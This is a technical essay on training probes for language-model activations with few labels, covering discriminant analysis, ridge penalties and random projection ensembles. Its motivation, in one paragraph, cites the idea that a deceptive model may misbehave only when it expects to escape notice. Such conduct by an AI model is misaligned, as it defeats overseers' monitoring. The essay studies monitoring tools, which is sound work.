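# Random projection ensembles for probes on model activations when labels are few

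## Probes, discriminant analysis and random projection

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input. Researchers train the probe without changing the network. They use probes to find out whether a language model's internal state carries a given piece of information, such as whether a statement is true, and to watch for misbehaviour that the model's output might not show. Activations have thousands of dimensions, but there may be only hundreds of labelled examples or fewer, and textbook classifiers work badly on such data. Statisticians have proposed using a random projection ensemble, which maps the data at random into a few dimensions, trains a simple classifier there, repeats this many times and combines the results.

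### How a text becomes one vector

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of p numbers for each token, called an activation. A 32-layer model reading a 50-token sentence produces 1,600 activations, and an ordinary probe takes one of them as input.

Researchers choose the layer mostly by trial and error. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, trained probes to tell factual from false answers and found that the best layer was 14 in Llama-3.1-8B, 16 in Mistral-7B and 18 in Qwen2.5-7B. Probes are usually trained on the last token's activations, because each position in these models can draw only on the text before it. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used the full stop at the end of a statement, because swapping activations there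 between a run on a true statement and a run on a false one changed the model's true-or-false answer. Another option is to pool all positions into one vector. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compared the average over tokens, the maximum in each coordinate, the last token alone and a weighted average, none of which changes p.

The model's architecture fixes p. The three small models in Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026), *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, have 2,048 dimensions (Qwen2.5-3B), 2,304 (Gemma-2-2b) and 3,072 (Llama-3.2-3B). Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096, and the worked figures below use that value.

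The number of labelled examples, n, depends on the task. A template such as "The city of X is in Y" yields more than a thousand simple true and false statements, but verified cases of a model deceiving its user may be rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that training may have removed most of the unsafe behaviour, or that a deceptive model may misbehave only when it expects to escape notice. Normal behaviour is plentiful in either case, so they trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples, with 1,750 negative ones in a spam-detection task and 340 in a test of honesty. Even the larger set has fewer than half as many examples as the model they probed for spam has dimensions (3,584). They also had another language model write extra spam. Doubling the positive set this way helped about as much as doubling the real examples would have, but expanding it tenfold or twentyfold made the probes worse.

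### Why a perfect fit means nothing

A linear probe computes a score wᵀx + b from an activation x, where w is a list of p weights and b is an offset, and uses the sign of the score to assign the example to one of two classes. Probe quality is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so b has no effect on it, and a probe with a high AUROC can still classify poorly if b is badly chosen.

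A linear probe has p weights, and each of the n labelled examples imposes one condition on them. If n is at most p and the activations are linearly independent, as they almost always are for continuous data, then the equations wᵀxᵢ = yᵢ, with labels coded as +1 and −1, have an exact solution for every choice of labels, even random ones. *Overfitting of Spectral Gradient Descent* (2026) contains a similar lemma for a data model in which some labels may be wrong. Once the dimension of the noise reaches n, a linear boundary fits all the observed labels, including the wrong ones, with probability one.

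The freedom does not stop at n = p. Thomas Cover counted the possibilities in 1965 for points in general position, meaning that no p of them are linearly dependent. Of the 2ⁿ ways to label n such points, a plane through the origin can realise

2 · [C(n−1, 0) + C(n−1, 1) + … + C(n−1, p−1)],

where C(a, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of a. Divided by 2ⁿ, this is the probability that n − 1 fair coin tosses give at most p − 1 heads. It equals 1 for n up to p and exactly one half at n = 2p. The drop around that point is sharp when p is large, as one can see from the normal approximation in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, a New York University note. At p = 4,096, a plane can realise practically every labelling of 1.9p points and practically none of 2.1p.

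So 100% accuracy on the training set is not evidence that a model represents anything. The probe has to score well on examples it has not seen. As a control, Lee and colleagues trained probes on random labels. Their smallest dataset has 4,135 examples, which leaves about 3,300 for training in each round of five-fold cross-validation. That is fewer than the dimensions of any of their three main models, so those probes could fit any labels. On held-out examples, the controls scored an AUROC of 0.500, the level of chance.

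### Logistic regression and the mean difference

Logistic regression is the most common way to choose w. With an L2 penalty, which discourages large weights, it minimises

(1/n) Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−yᵢ(wᵀxᵢ + b))) + (λ/2)‖w‖².

The penalty is necessary when p exceeds n. If some w separates the training examples, each doubling of w and b lowers the first term further, so without the penalty no finite minimum exists. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) start from this problem in *RAPTOR* because they find that labelled activations are often nearly separable. They rescale each coordinate to unit variance, try several values of λ, keep the one with the best validation accuracy, and refit.

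That validation set took 16% of their examples. Regularisation takes little computing time, but tuning its strength this way uses up labelled examples. With three positives, none can be spared, so Tyagi and Heimersheim fixed the strength in advance for their main results. They used C = 1, where C is a parameter that software often uses in place of λ, with λ = 1/(nC).

The mean-difference probe has nothing to tune. Its direction is the average activation of the positive class minus the average of the negative class:

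w = μ̂₁ − μ̂₀.

The mean-difference probe is, in direction, a limiting case of penalised logistic regression. As the penalty λ grows, the logistic probe's weights shrink towards zero and their direction approaches the mean difference, measured in whatever coordinates the probe uses.

Marks and Tegmark argued for the mean difference because it can identify a better direction than logistic regression. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated feature along another, at an oblique angle to the first. Logistic regression will tilt w away from the truth direction to cancel interference from the unrelated feature. The mean difference will stay along the truth direction if the feature varies independently of truth. However, the tilt helps when classifying new examples from the same source, so for that purpose they multiplied the mean difference by an inverse covariance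 matrix. They point out that the corrected probe is the same as linear discriminant analysis.

### Linear and quadratic discriminant analysis

Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) begins with a model of the data. Each class is Gaussian, with mean μ₀ or μ₁, and the two classes share a covariance matrix Σ, a p × p table of how each pair of coordinates varies together within a class. Write π₀ and π₁ for the proportions of the classes. In the logarithm of the ratio between the two class probabilities the quadratic terms cancel, which leaves a linear score wᵀx + b with

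w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

b = −½(μ₁ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₁ − μ₀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ₀) + log(π₁/π₀).

The factor Σ⁻¹ reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the label. For example, suppose two uncorrelated coordinates have within-class variances of 100 and 1, and the class means differ by 3 in the noisy coordinate and 1 in the quiet one. The mean-difference probe puts three times as much weight on the noisy coordinate and reaches an AUROC of 0.59. LDA uses weights of 0.03 and 1 and reaches 0.77. The two probes agree only if the within-class noise is the same in all directions, and Lee and colleagues report that in activations it is far from uniform.

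The natural measure of how hard the task is comes from the same formula. The separation Δ, or Mahalanobis distance, is the distance between the class means in units of within-class standard deviation:

Δ² = (μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀).

When the two classes are equally common and all parameters are known exactly, LDA misclassifies an example with probability Φ(−Δ/2), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. No classifier can have a lower error rate under this model. A separation of Δ = 4 gives an error rate of 2.3%.

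Quadratic discriminant analysis (QDA) gives each class a covariance matrix of its own, Σ₀ and Σ₁. The quadratic terms no longer cancel. Deb, Mukhopadhyay and Dutta (2025), in *Ultrahigh-dimensional Quadratic Discriminant Analysis Using Random Projections*, state the rule for any number of classes; for two, it assigns x to class 1 when the following log-discriminant is positive:

D(x) = log(π₁/π₀) − ½ log(det Σ₁ / det Σ₀) − ½(x − μ₁)ᵀΣ₁⁻¹(x − μ₁) + ½(x − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(x − μ₀).

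The last two terms compare how far x lies from each class mean, with each distance measured in units of that class's spread. The determinants correct for a widely spread class having lower density at the same scaled distance. The boundary is a curved surface, and QDA can separate classes with identical means if they differ in spread or correlation, which no linear probe can do under the Gaussian model.

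This flexibility requires many parameters. A covariance matrix is symmetric, so it has p(p + 1)/2 free entries. At p = 4,096 that is about 8.4 million, and QDA needs two such matrices, while the mean-difference probe needs 4,096 weights. A hundred labelled activations contain 409,600 numbers, about a twentieth of the number of free entries in one covariance matrix.

The estimated Σ has no inverse here. After subtracting the two class averages, 100 examples span at most 98 directions, so the estimate shows zero variance in the other 3,998 or more. The problem is worse for QDA, which estimates a separate matrix for each class, because ten positive examples span only nine directions. A pseudo-inverse can be used instead, giving zero weight to directions with no sample variance, but LDA with a pseudo-inverse can fall to the level of guessing as p/n grows. Shrinkage makes the estimated matrix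 invertible by pulling it towards a simple target, such as a multiple of the identity.

### Random projection and what it preserves

Random projection shrinks each activation from p numbers to d, with d much smaller than p, by multiplying it by a random d × p matrix R. R does not depend on the labels. A standard choice is to fill R with independent Gaussian numbers of mean 0 and variance 1/d. Deb and colleagues also try a much sparser matrix, whose entries are all 0 except for a fraction 1/√p that are +1 or −1. At p = 4,096, one entry in 64 is non-zero.

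The usual justification for random projection is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. Cannings (2019), in *Random projections*, gives a version with explicit constants. Take n distinct points, a tolerance ε between 0 and 1, and an acceptable probability of failure δ. If

d > 16 log(n/δ) / ε²,

then with probability greater than 1 − δ, every pair of points satisfies

1 − ε < ‖Rxᵢ − Rxⱼ‖² / ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² < 1 + ε.

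The proof starts with one fixed pair, for which each of the d coordinates of R(xᵢ − xⱼ) is Gaussian with variance ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/d. The ratio in the middle is therefore an average of d squared standard normals. It has mean 1 and variance 2/d, and the probability that it differs from 1 by more than ε is at most 2exp(−dε²/8). Summing this probability over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs gives the bound. The variance of the coordinates does not depend on the original dimension p, so p does not appear in the bound, and n enters only through its logarithm.

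Cannings illustrates the lemma with 1,000 points in a million dimensions, for which about 18,000 dimensions are enough when ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. But for a probe with 100 activations of 4,096 dimensions, the bound at the same ε and δ is about 14,700, more than three times the original dimension. Raising ε to 0.5 lowers the bound to about 590. The projection ensembles that Cannings describes typically use d of 10 or less, where the lemma gives no guarantee.

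A more basic difficulty is that the lemma concerns distances between points, whereas a classifier depends on the distance between classes relative to the noise within them. If the noise is equal in all p directions and we project onto d random perpendicular directions, the noise in each remaining direction is unchanged, but the difference between the class means keeps, on average, only a fraction d/p of its squared length. Multiplying everything by √(p/d) restores the distances between points, as the lemma requires, but it magnifies signal and noise equally. *Exact Limits of Random Projections for Preserving Geometry* (Sao, 2026) derives this fraction exactly. With p = 4,096 and d = 64, a separation of 4 falls to about 0.5, and the best possible error rate rises from 2.3% to 40%. At d = 10, it rises to 46%. Differences in the shape of the covariance matrix, which QDA also uses, shrink even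 more if they are spread over many directions, to about (d/p)² of their original size, although a difference concentrated in a few strong directions can survive.

Sao also shows that data can lose all their information while the distances between points stay within the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound. For Gaussian data with equal noise in all directions, replacing every point with a random position in d dimensions, unrelated to the original, satisfies the bound with high probability when d is of the same order as the lemma prescribes. This works because all pairs of points in such data are nearly equally far apart in high dimensions. At p = 4,096 their squared distances vary by only about 2% around the average, so a tolerance of 10% permits complete scrambling. Real activations have unequal variances, and their distances vary more than this. Even so, Lee and colleagues found that the mean-difference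 direction accounted for less than 3% of the total variance of their activations, although the classes stood 1.2 to 1.6 standard deviations apart along it. A projection can preserve distances fairly well and still lose a component of that size.

Unequal variances can also make a random projection less likely to keep classes apart. *Is margin preserved after random projection?* (Shi, Shen and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two positive points at (−1, 1) and (1, 1) and two negative points at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). Projecting onto a random line keeps the classes apart half of the time. If the horizontal coordinates are stretched to −10 and 10, the vertical gap between the classes stays the same, but the chance that a random line keeps them apart falls to about 6%, and it tends to zero with further stretching. Shi and colleagues prove that a gap survives projection if it is large relative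 to the lengths of the vectors. For a gap of a tenth of that length and 100 examples, though, their bound requires roughly 20,000 dimensions.

A classifier built on a single projection to a few dimensions is therefore usually poor, and Cannings remarks that most such projections do no better than a random guess. But the projected covariance matrix is small enough to estimate, with 55 free entries at d = 10 compared with 8.4 million in the full p dimensions. Many projections together may also recover what each one loses, since the complete set of a distribution's low-dimensional projections determines the distribution. However, an L2 penalty or a shrunken covariance matrix also makes the problem manageable, without discarding any of the p dimensions. Does a random projection ensemble improve a probe that has few labels, or is ordinary regularisation enough?

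## Theory: why discriminant classifiers fall to chance when labels are few

LDA estimates the class averages and the covariance matrix from the labelled examples, then inverts the matrix. With few labels, either a bad inverse or noisy averages can reduce its accuracy to near chance, even when the classes are well separated. Regularisation can repair a bad inverse, but overcoming noisy averages takes more labels or outside knowledge of where the classes differ.

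### LDA with a pseudo-inverse

The result usually cited here comes from Bickel and Levina (2004), *Some theory for Fisher's linear discriminant function, 'naive Bayes', and some alternatives*. They consider two equally common Gaussian classes with a shared covariance matrix Σ, and a Fisher discriminant that uses the pseudo-inverse of the sample covariance in place of Σ⁻¹. They assume that the separation Δ is at least some constant c, and that the eigenvalues of Σ (the variances along its principal directions) lie between two positive constants. They also assume that the class means become small in later coordinates, so that an estimator which shrinks those coordinates recovers the means with vanishing error. If p/n grows without bound, the worst-case error over all means and covariances that meet these conditions tends to one half, however large c is.

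The proof needs only one bad covariance matrix, and the identity will do. Write ĝ for the estimated difference between the means, and let v₁, v₂, … and s₁, s₂, … be the eigenvectors and non-zero eigenvalues of the sample covariance. With aᵢ = ĝᵀvᵢ, the accuracy is approximately

Φ( ½ Σᵢ sᵢ⁻¹aᵢ² / √(Σᵢ sᵢ⁻²aᵢ²) ) ≤ Φ( ½ √(Σᵢ aᵢ²) ),

where the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The sum on the right is the squared length of the part of ĝ that lies in the span of the eigenvectors. When the noise is equal in all directions, that span is a random subspace of about n dimensions. It captures on average a fraction n/p of the squared length of ĝ, which goes to zero.

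Pseudo-inverse LDA therefore loses separation in the same way as a single random projection onto about n dimensions. At p = 4,096 and n = 100, the span has 98 dimensions and keeps 2.4% of the squared length. A separation of 3 falls to 0.46, which lowers the best possible accuracy from 93% to 59%.

Bickel and Levina compared LDA with the independence rule, or naive Bayes, which sets all correlations to zero and keeps only the p variances. This rule never has to invert a singular matrix, so it loses no directions. A sample can estimate all p variances accurately as long as (log p)/n tends to zero. The worst-case accuracy then tends to

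Φ( c√K / (1 + K) ),

where K is the largest ratio that the conditions allow between the biggest and smallest eigenvalues of the correlation matrix. If K = 1, this is Φ(c/2), the best possible. For one set of leukaemia gene-expression data, Bickel and Levina put K at roughly 30, which with c = 3 guarantees an accuracy of 70%. As K grows without bound, the guarantee falls to 50%.

The independence rule also needs the assumption about the means to stay above chance. Activations have no natural order in which later coordinates matter less, so a probe can't shrink its averages in this way. Fan and Fan (2008), in *High-Dimensional Classification Using Features Annealed Independence Rules*, dropped the assumption and used plain class averages. They proved that the independence rule can then also do no better than guessing, because small errors in thousands of coordinates add up.

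### Why error can peak when n is close to p

A sample covariance matrix can be invertible and still give bad weights. Under the Marchenko–Pastur law, if every true variance is 1 and the number of examples n and the number of dimensions p grow in proportion, the sample eigenvalues spread over the interval from (1 − √(p/n))² to (1 + √(p/n))². When n is twice p, they run from 0.09 to 2.91. LDA divides by these values, so it gives some directions 34 times as much weight as others that are equally noisy. As n falls towards p, the smallest eigenvalues approach zero, and the largest weights go to the directions whose variance the sample underestimates most.

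Once n is below p, the smallest non-zero eigenvalues move away from zero again. At p = 4,096 and n = 100, the non-zero eigenvalues lie between about 29 and 55. These are far too large, but they are similar to each other, so the relative weights inside the span are reasonable. The classifier loses accuracy because the pseudo-inverse leaves out every direction outside the span.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *High Dimensional Binary Classification under Label Shift*, used the Marchenko–Pastur law to derive the accuracy of pseudo-inverse LDA. For equal class sizes it tends to

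Φ( f · Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4p/n)) ),

where f = √(1 − p/n) if n > p, and f = √(n(p − n))/p if n < p. They state this for any shared covariance, although for n < p the argument strictly needs equal noise in all directions. The factor f measures the harm done by the inverse. It falls to zero as n approaches p, and for n < p it never exceeds one half, the value at n = p/2. Simulations with n = 200 and varying p followed the predicted curve.

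For a probe with p = 4,096 and Δ = 3, the formula gives 71% accuracy at 2,400 examples, about 50% at 4,096, and 71% again at roughly 5,000.

In *The Peaking Phenomenon in Semi-supervised Learning*, Krijthe and Loog (2016) tested this explanation in a simulation. They added two labelled examples at a time but kept the number of directions in the inverse fixed. The error then tended to fall, so the rise before the peak seems to come from new directions entering the inverse with badly estimated variances.

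They also tried estimating the covariance from unlabelled examples, which are easy to collect for probes. With 50 dimensions and 10 labelled examples per class, adding unlabelled examples raised the error to its peak faster than adding labelled ones did, and the error then fell more slowly. When the classes were far apart, a classifier with infinitely many unlabelled examples was usually still worse than one trained on the labelled examples alone.

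A likely reason is that a covariance estimated without labels includes the difference between the class means as if it were noise. Inverting that covariance then reduces the weight on the direction the classifier needs, by a factor of 1 + Δ²/4 when the classes are equally common, or 3.25 at Δ = 3. If one unlabelled example in a hundred is positive, the factor at the same Δ is only 1.09, so this problem should be small for a probe for rare behaviour.

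### Noise in the class averages

To isolate the effect of errors in the class averages, suppose the noise has variance 1 in every direction and the probe uses the mean difference ĝ as its direction, with n/2 examples in each class. The error in each coordinate of a class average then has variance 2/n, so the error in each coordinate of ĝ has variance 4/n. The probe scores a new example x by ĝᵀ(x − m), where m is the midpoint between the two averages.

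For an example from the positive class, the expected score is about Δ²/2. The errors in ĝ hardly change this, because a random error in thousands of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the true difference. The standard deviation of the score is the length of ĝ. The true difference contributes Δ² to its squared length, and p errors contribute 4/n each. Dividing one by the other gives

accuracy ≈ Φ( Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 4p/n)) ).

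Fan and Fan prove a more general version that allows unequal class sizes. The formula is also the f = 1 case of Cheng and colleagues' formula.

At p = 4,096 and Δ = 3, the mean-difference probe is 56% accurate with 20 labelled examples, 63% with 100 and 81% with 1,000. The best possible accuracy is 93%. The AUROCs are 0.59, 0.69 and 0.90, against a best possible 0.98. With 100 examples, noise makes up 95% of the squared length of ĝ, and the probe's direction is 77 degrees away from the true one.

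The same formula applies to LDA with the exact covariance matrix, whatever its shape, because multiplying by Σ⁻¹ is equivalent to rescaling the data so that the noise is equal in all directions. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2011), in *Sparse Linear Discriminant Analysis by Thresholding for High Dimensional Data*, proved that when p/n grows without bound, the accuracy of LDA falls toward chance even with the exact covariance, unless Δ² grows at least as fast as √(p/n). With 100 examples at p = 4,096, LDA would need a separation Δ of about 4.8 to reach 80% accuracy, while the best possible probe would make mistakes less than 1% of the time at that separation.

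If nothing is known about the direction of the difference between the class means, no method has lower error than averaging the examples in each class. *Theoretical Insights Into Multiclass Classification* (2020) proves that this holds asymptotically when classes are balanced, noise is equal in all directions, and the class means are drawn at random from a spherical Gaussian. Under those assumptions, the 63% accuracy at n = 100 is a ceiling for every kind of probe.

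Outside knowledge of where the classes differ can raise the best accuracy a probe can reach. If the classes differed only in 100 known coordinates, the probe could ignore the rest, and its accuracy with 100 examples would rise from 63% to 89%. The methods proposed by Fan and Fan and by Shao and colleagues assume that the classes differ mainly in relatively few coordinates, and use the data to find them.

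Probes for rare behaviour are trained on classes of very unequal size. With n₁ positive and n₀ negative examples, the term 4/n becomes 1/n₁ + 1/n₀, so the rare class determines most of the noise. One of Tyagi and Heimersheim's tests has 10 positives and 1,750 negatives, which give class averages about as informative as those from 40 examples split evenly. With their p of 3,584, a separation of 3 would give an AUROC of 0.63.

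The offset b can fail completely in such a case. Noise in the average of ten positives adds about p/n₁ = 358 to its squared distance from any new example, while the true squared separation is only 9. A rule that picks the nearer average would therefore label almost every example negative. The AUROC is unaffected because it does not depend on b. Cheng and colleagues find that the error on a balanced test set approaches 50% as the training classes become more unequal.

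### Quadratic discriminants

QDA is also vulnerable to noisy estimates of the class means. Li and Shao (2015), in *Sparse Quadratic Discriminant Analysis for High Dimensional Data*, constructed an example in which the classifier uses the true covariance matrices. One class has variance 1 in every coordinate. The other has variance 2 in K coordinates, about 0.56 in another K, and 1 in the rest. The class means are equal, but QDA estimates them separately.

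With the true means, QDA would become perfect as K grows, because each coordinate whose variance differs between the classes adds evidence. With estimated means, its accuracy falls to chance if p/n grows without bound and K grows more slowly than √(p/n). The estimated means differ by chance in all p coordinates, which adds a random term of order √(p/n) to the discriminant, while the evidence from the variances is only of order K. At p = 4,096 and K = 50, a normal approximation gives an error of about 2% with the true means, 22% with 100 labelled examples and 36% with 20.

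A classifier that used one common mean for both classes would avoid this noise, so the example doesn't show that accurate covariance matrices are useless. It is also a single case and doesn't prove anything about QDA in general. Deb and colleagues cite it as a reason to use random projections, but they say only that QDA "may" perform as poorly as guessing.

Estimating the covariance matrices makes the problem worse. *Quadratic Discriminant Analysis under Moderate Dimension* (Yang and Cheng, 2018) found that QDA can be as bad as guessing when p grows only in proportion to n, even if the two classes differ greatly. The known guarantees also allow p to grow faster for LDA than for QDA. Shao and colleagues prove that LDA comes close to the best possible error if p grows more slowly than roughly the square root of n. Li and Shao's corresponding result for QDA, when the difference between the classes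 stays bounded, requires p to grow more slowly than the fifth root of n.

Ridge LDA needs only one covariance matrix, but *A Large Dimensional Study of Regularized Discriminant Analysis Classifiers* (2017) notes that this classifier does not seem to exploit differences between the classes' covariance matrices.

### What ridge and shrinkage repair

Ridge LDA adds a constant λ to every eigenvalue of the sample covariance before inverting it:

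w = (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹(μ̂₁ − μ̂₀).

Adding λ to each eigenvalue of the covariance prevents any direction from receiving a very large weight. If λ = 1, for example, an eigenvalue of 0.001 becomes 1.001. Directions with no sample variance receive a weight of 1/λ instead of zero. Shrinking the covariance towards a multiple of the identity has the same effect, apart from an overall scale.

Cheng and colleagues also derive the accuracy of ridge LDA. For balanced classes, only the factor f changes, so the term 4p/n, which comes from the noisy averages, is the same as before. The new f is the average of 1/(s + λ) over the sample eigenvalues s, including zeros, divided by the root mean square of the same quantity. The average can't exceed the root mean square, so f is at most 1. It approaches 1 as λ grows and ridge LDA turns into the mean difference.

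Accuracy from these formulas at p = 4,096 and Δ = 3, with equal noise in all directions and balanced classes:

| Labelled examples (n) | LDA, pseudo-inverse | LDA, ridge with λ = 1 | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 56% | 56% |
| 100 | 52% | 63% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 80% | 81% |
| 2,400 | 71% | 85% | 87% |
| 4,096 | 50% | 88% | 89% |
| 8,192 | 83% | 90% | 91% |

Ridge removes the peak in error at n = p. At n = 100 it raises accuracy by 11 percentage points, to 63%. The remaining 30-point gap to the best possible accuracy, 93%, comes from error in the estimated class averages, and no value of λ can close it.

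Two related results support using a large ridge penalty. *Classification of Heavy-tailed Features in High Dimensions* (2023) cites an earlier finding that the best ridge penalty for two balanced Gaussian clusters is infinite, whatever the ratio of examples to dimensions. *Binary Classification of Gaussian Mixtures* (2020) allows the variances to differ somewhat, provided that none dominates, and shows that an upper bound on the error falls steadily as the penalty grows.

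Equal noise favors the mean difference, though, because it leaves LDA with nothing to correct. Activations have very unequal variances, so the best penalty for them may well be finite.

### When a few directions hold most of the variance

For a general covariance matrix, the errors in the averages are largest in the directions where activations vary most. Write σ² for the variance along the true difference between the means, and D for the length of that difference divided by σ. The derivation above then gives, for the mean-difference probe,

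accuracy ≈ Φ( D² / (2√(D² + 4p_eff/n)) ), with p_eff = tr(Σ²)/σ⁴.

The effective dimension p_eff replaces p. It is the sum of (variance/σ²)² over all principal directions. If all variances are equal, each direction contributes 1 and p_eff = p. A direction whose variance is a tenth of σ² contributes only 0.01.

Suppose 100 of the 4,096 directions have variance 1 and the others have variance 0.01. Then p_eff is about 100 if the class means differ along one of the high-variance directions, but about a million, far more than p, if they differ along a low-variance one. The next table gives the accuracy with 100 labelled examples and a separation of 3. Both versions of LDA use the true covariance matrix, so only the estimated class means are noisy.

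| Direction of the class difference | Mean difference | LDA with ridge, λ = 0.1 | LDA, no ridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (variance 1) | 89% | 88% | 63% |
| Weak (variance 0.01) | 51% | 57% | 63% |

In the first row, LDA without ridge does much worse than a probe that ignores the covariance. Dividing by the variances magnifies the errors in the averages along 3,996 weak directions until they count as much as those along the strong ones. Ridge reduces these errors by giving less weight to the weak directions, which lowers accuracy when the signal lies there. *Structural Effect and Spectral Enhancement of High-Dimensional Regularized Linear Discriminant Analysis* (2025) treats the harder case of an estimated covariance matrix. It approximates the error of ridge LDA, with bounds on the approximation error at finite n and p, and finds that the error likewise depends on how the mean difference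 lines up with the covariance.

*Asymptotic Properties of Support Vector Machines in High-Dimension, Low-Sample-Size Settings* (2026) analyses an extreme case, with one training example from each class. A support vector machine, a linear classifier that maximises the gap between the classes, then has the same boundary as the mean-difference classifier. The analysis assumes one direction, unrelated to the label, whose variance grows with the squared distance between the class means. As the number of dimensions p grows, the other noise averages out, leaving a one-dimensional problem with two observations. The error rises with the variance of that direction, and accuracy falls to chance. A low-dimensional problem can therefore still be hard if the strongest direction is irrelevant to the label and there are too few labelled examples to average it out.

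Real activations may be closer to the favourable case. In one model with 2,304 dimensions, Bhandari and colleagues kept 90% of a small neural-network probe's above-chance AUROC using only the 128 strongest directions, at least on the dataset it was trained on.

### Which probes the theorems cover

Bickel and Levina's proof that accuracy falls to chance applies to LDA with a pseudo-inverse, not to ridge LDA, the mean difference or penalised logistic regression. It is also a worst-case result, so LDA may do better on a given model's activations than with the identity covariance used in the proof. The proof assumes that all variances stay within fixed bounds, which is doubtful for activations, and the guarantee for the independence rule depends on the same assumption.

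If the noise is equal in all directions and nothing is known about where the means differ, the limit set by noisy averages applies to every probe, including logistic regression and neural networks. But activations may not satisfy these assumptions, and a large separation can overcome the noise, so Tyagi and Heimersheim's report of reliable probes with a handful of positives doesn't contradict the theory. With ten positives at p = 3,584, an AUROC of 0.95 would require a separation of nearly 7 if the noise were equal in all directions, but much less if the effective dimension were far below p.

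With plentiful labels, neither problem matters much. Bhandari and colleagues had at least 280 training examples per dimension, which puts f above 0.998, and shrinkage barely changed their LDA probes.

A random projection ensemble uses the same class averages as the other probes, so it has no extra information about where the classes differ. *Asymptotic Analysis of an Ensemble of Randomly Projected Linear Discriminants* (Niyazi, Kammoun and colleagues, 2020) shows that when the ensemble averages LDA scores, the projections act on the covariance estimate as a ridge penalty does.

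## Theory: averaging linear discriminants over random projections

LDA trained in one random projection does little better than guessing, so Durrant and Kabán (2013), in *Random Projections as Regularizers*, trained LDA in many projections and averaged the scores. Their 2014 paper of the same title gives the full theory. Averaging recovers most of the accuracy lost in each projection, but with enough projections the result is nearly the same classifier as ridge LDA, with d setting the strength of the penalty.

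### The algorithm

1. Draw a d × p matrix R with independent standard Gaussian entries.
2. Multiply every training activation by R, which turns p numbers into d.
3. Fit ordinary LDA to the d-dimensional data. Its covariance estimate is RΣ̂Rᵀ, a d × d matrix that has an inverse if d is small enough compared with n.
4. Repeat with B independent matrices, average the B scores, and assign an example to class 1 if the average is positive.

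Write ĝ for the estimated difference between the class means and m for the midpoint between the class averages. The LDA score in one projection is then

ĝᵀRᵀ(RΣ̂Rᵀ)⁻¹R(x − m) + log(π̂₁/π̂₀).

Durrant and Kabán leave out the last term, which is zero for balanced classes. The scale of R has no effect, because doubling R divides the inverse by four and the two outer factors together multiply the result by four.

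Each score is linear in x, with weights Rᵀ(RΣ̂Rᵀ)⁻¹Rĝ. The average of B such scores is therefore also linear, with a single weight vector of length p and a single offset. After training, one can discard the random matrices, so the ensemble takes as much compute to run as any other linear probe, whatever the value of B.

The dimension d has an upper limit. When n is at most p, Σ̂ normally has rank ρ = n − 2, and RΣ̂Rᵀ is invertible for any d up to ρ. But if d is ρ or ρ − 1, some projections produce a nearly singular matrix and very large weights, so the average does not converge as B grows. Durrant and Kabán therefore require d ≤ ρ − 2, which allows at most 96 dimensions with 100 labelled examples. Both classes count towards n because LDA pools their covariance, so a probe with 10 positives and 1,750 negatives could use up to 1,756 dimensions if p is larger than n.

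### What a large ensemble puts in place of the inverse

As B grows, the averaged weight vector approaches Mĝ, where

M = E[Rᵀ(RΣ̂Rᵀ)⁻¹R]

and the expectation is over R, with the training data fixed. M replaces Σ⁻¹ in the LDA formula. Marzetta, Tucci and Simon (2010), in *A Random Matrix-Theoretic Approach to Handling Singular Covariance Estimates*, had proposed this matrix as an estimate of the inverse covariance when there are fewer measurements than dimensions.

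M has the same eigenvectors as Σ̂. To see why, write Σ̂ = UDUᵀ, where U holds the eigenvectors and D the eigenvalues. A Gaussian matrix has the same distribution after a rotation, so RU can stand in for R, and

M = U · E[Rᵀ(RDRᵀ)⁻¹R] · Uᵀ.

The expectation in the middle is a diagonal matrix. Flipping the sign of one column of R leaves the distribution of R unchanged but reverses the sign of every off-diagonal entry in the matching row and column of the expectation. Each of those entries therefore equals its own negative, so it is zero. The ensemble thus keeps the eigenvectors of Σ̂, including any errors in them, and changes only their weights.

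The weights are easiest to see at d = 1, where R is a single row of standard normal numbers r₁, …, r_p. The weight on eigenvector i is

E[ rᵢ² / (s₁r₁² + … + s_ρr_ρ²) ],

where s₁, …, s_ρ are the non-zero eigenvalues of Σ̂. If the sample has no variance in direction i, then rᵢ does not appear in the denominator, and the weight is the mean of one over the denominator. That is a positive number, finite once ρ is at least 3, and it is the same for all such directions. The pseudo-inverse would give them zero weight.

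For general d, Durrant and Kabán show that the weight in a direction with sample variance lies between d/(ρs_max) and d/(ρs_min), where s_max and s_min are the largest and smallest non-zero eigenvalues. In a direction without sample variance the same bounds hold with ρ − d − 1 in place of ρ. The largest weight is therefore at most

ρ/(ρ − d − 1) · s_max/s_min

times the smallest. With 100 examples, equal noise in all 4,096 directions and d = 49, the ratio is at most about 4.

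### The equivalent ridge penalty

In every projection, the trace of Σ̂Rᵀ(RΣ̂Rᵀ)⁻¹R equals the trace of a d × d identity matrix, which is d. So if one multiplies each eigenvalue of Σ̂ by the weight that M gives to its direction, the products always add up to exactly d. Ridge LDA gives a direction with eigenvalue s the weight 1/(s + λ), so its products are s/(s + λ). This suggests matching the two methods by solving

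Σᵢ sᵢ/(sᵢ + λ) = d

for λ. Niyazi and colleagues proved in 2020 that the match is right in the limit. When p, n and d are all large and of comparable size, M acts on the LDA score as (Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ does, with λ given by this equation.

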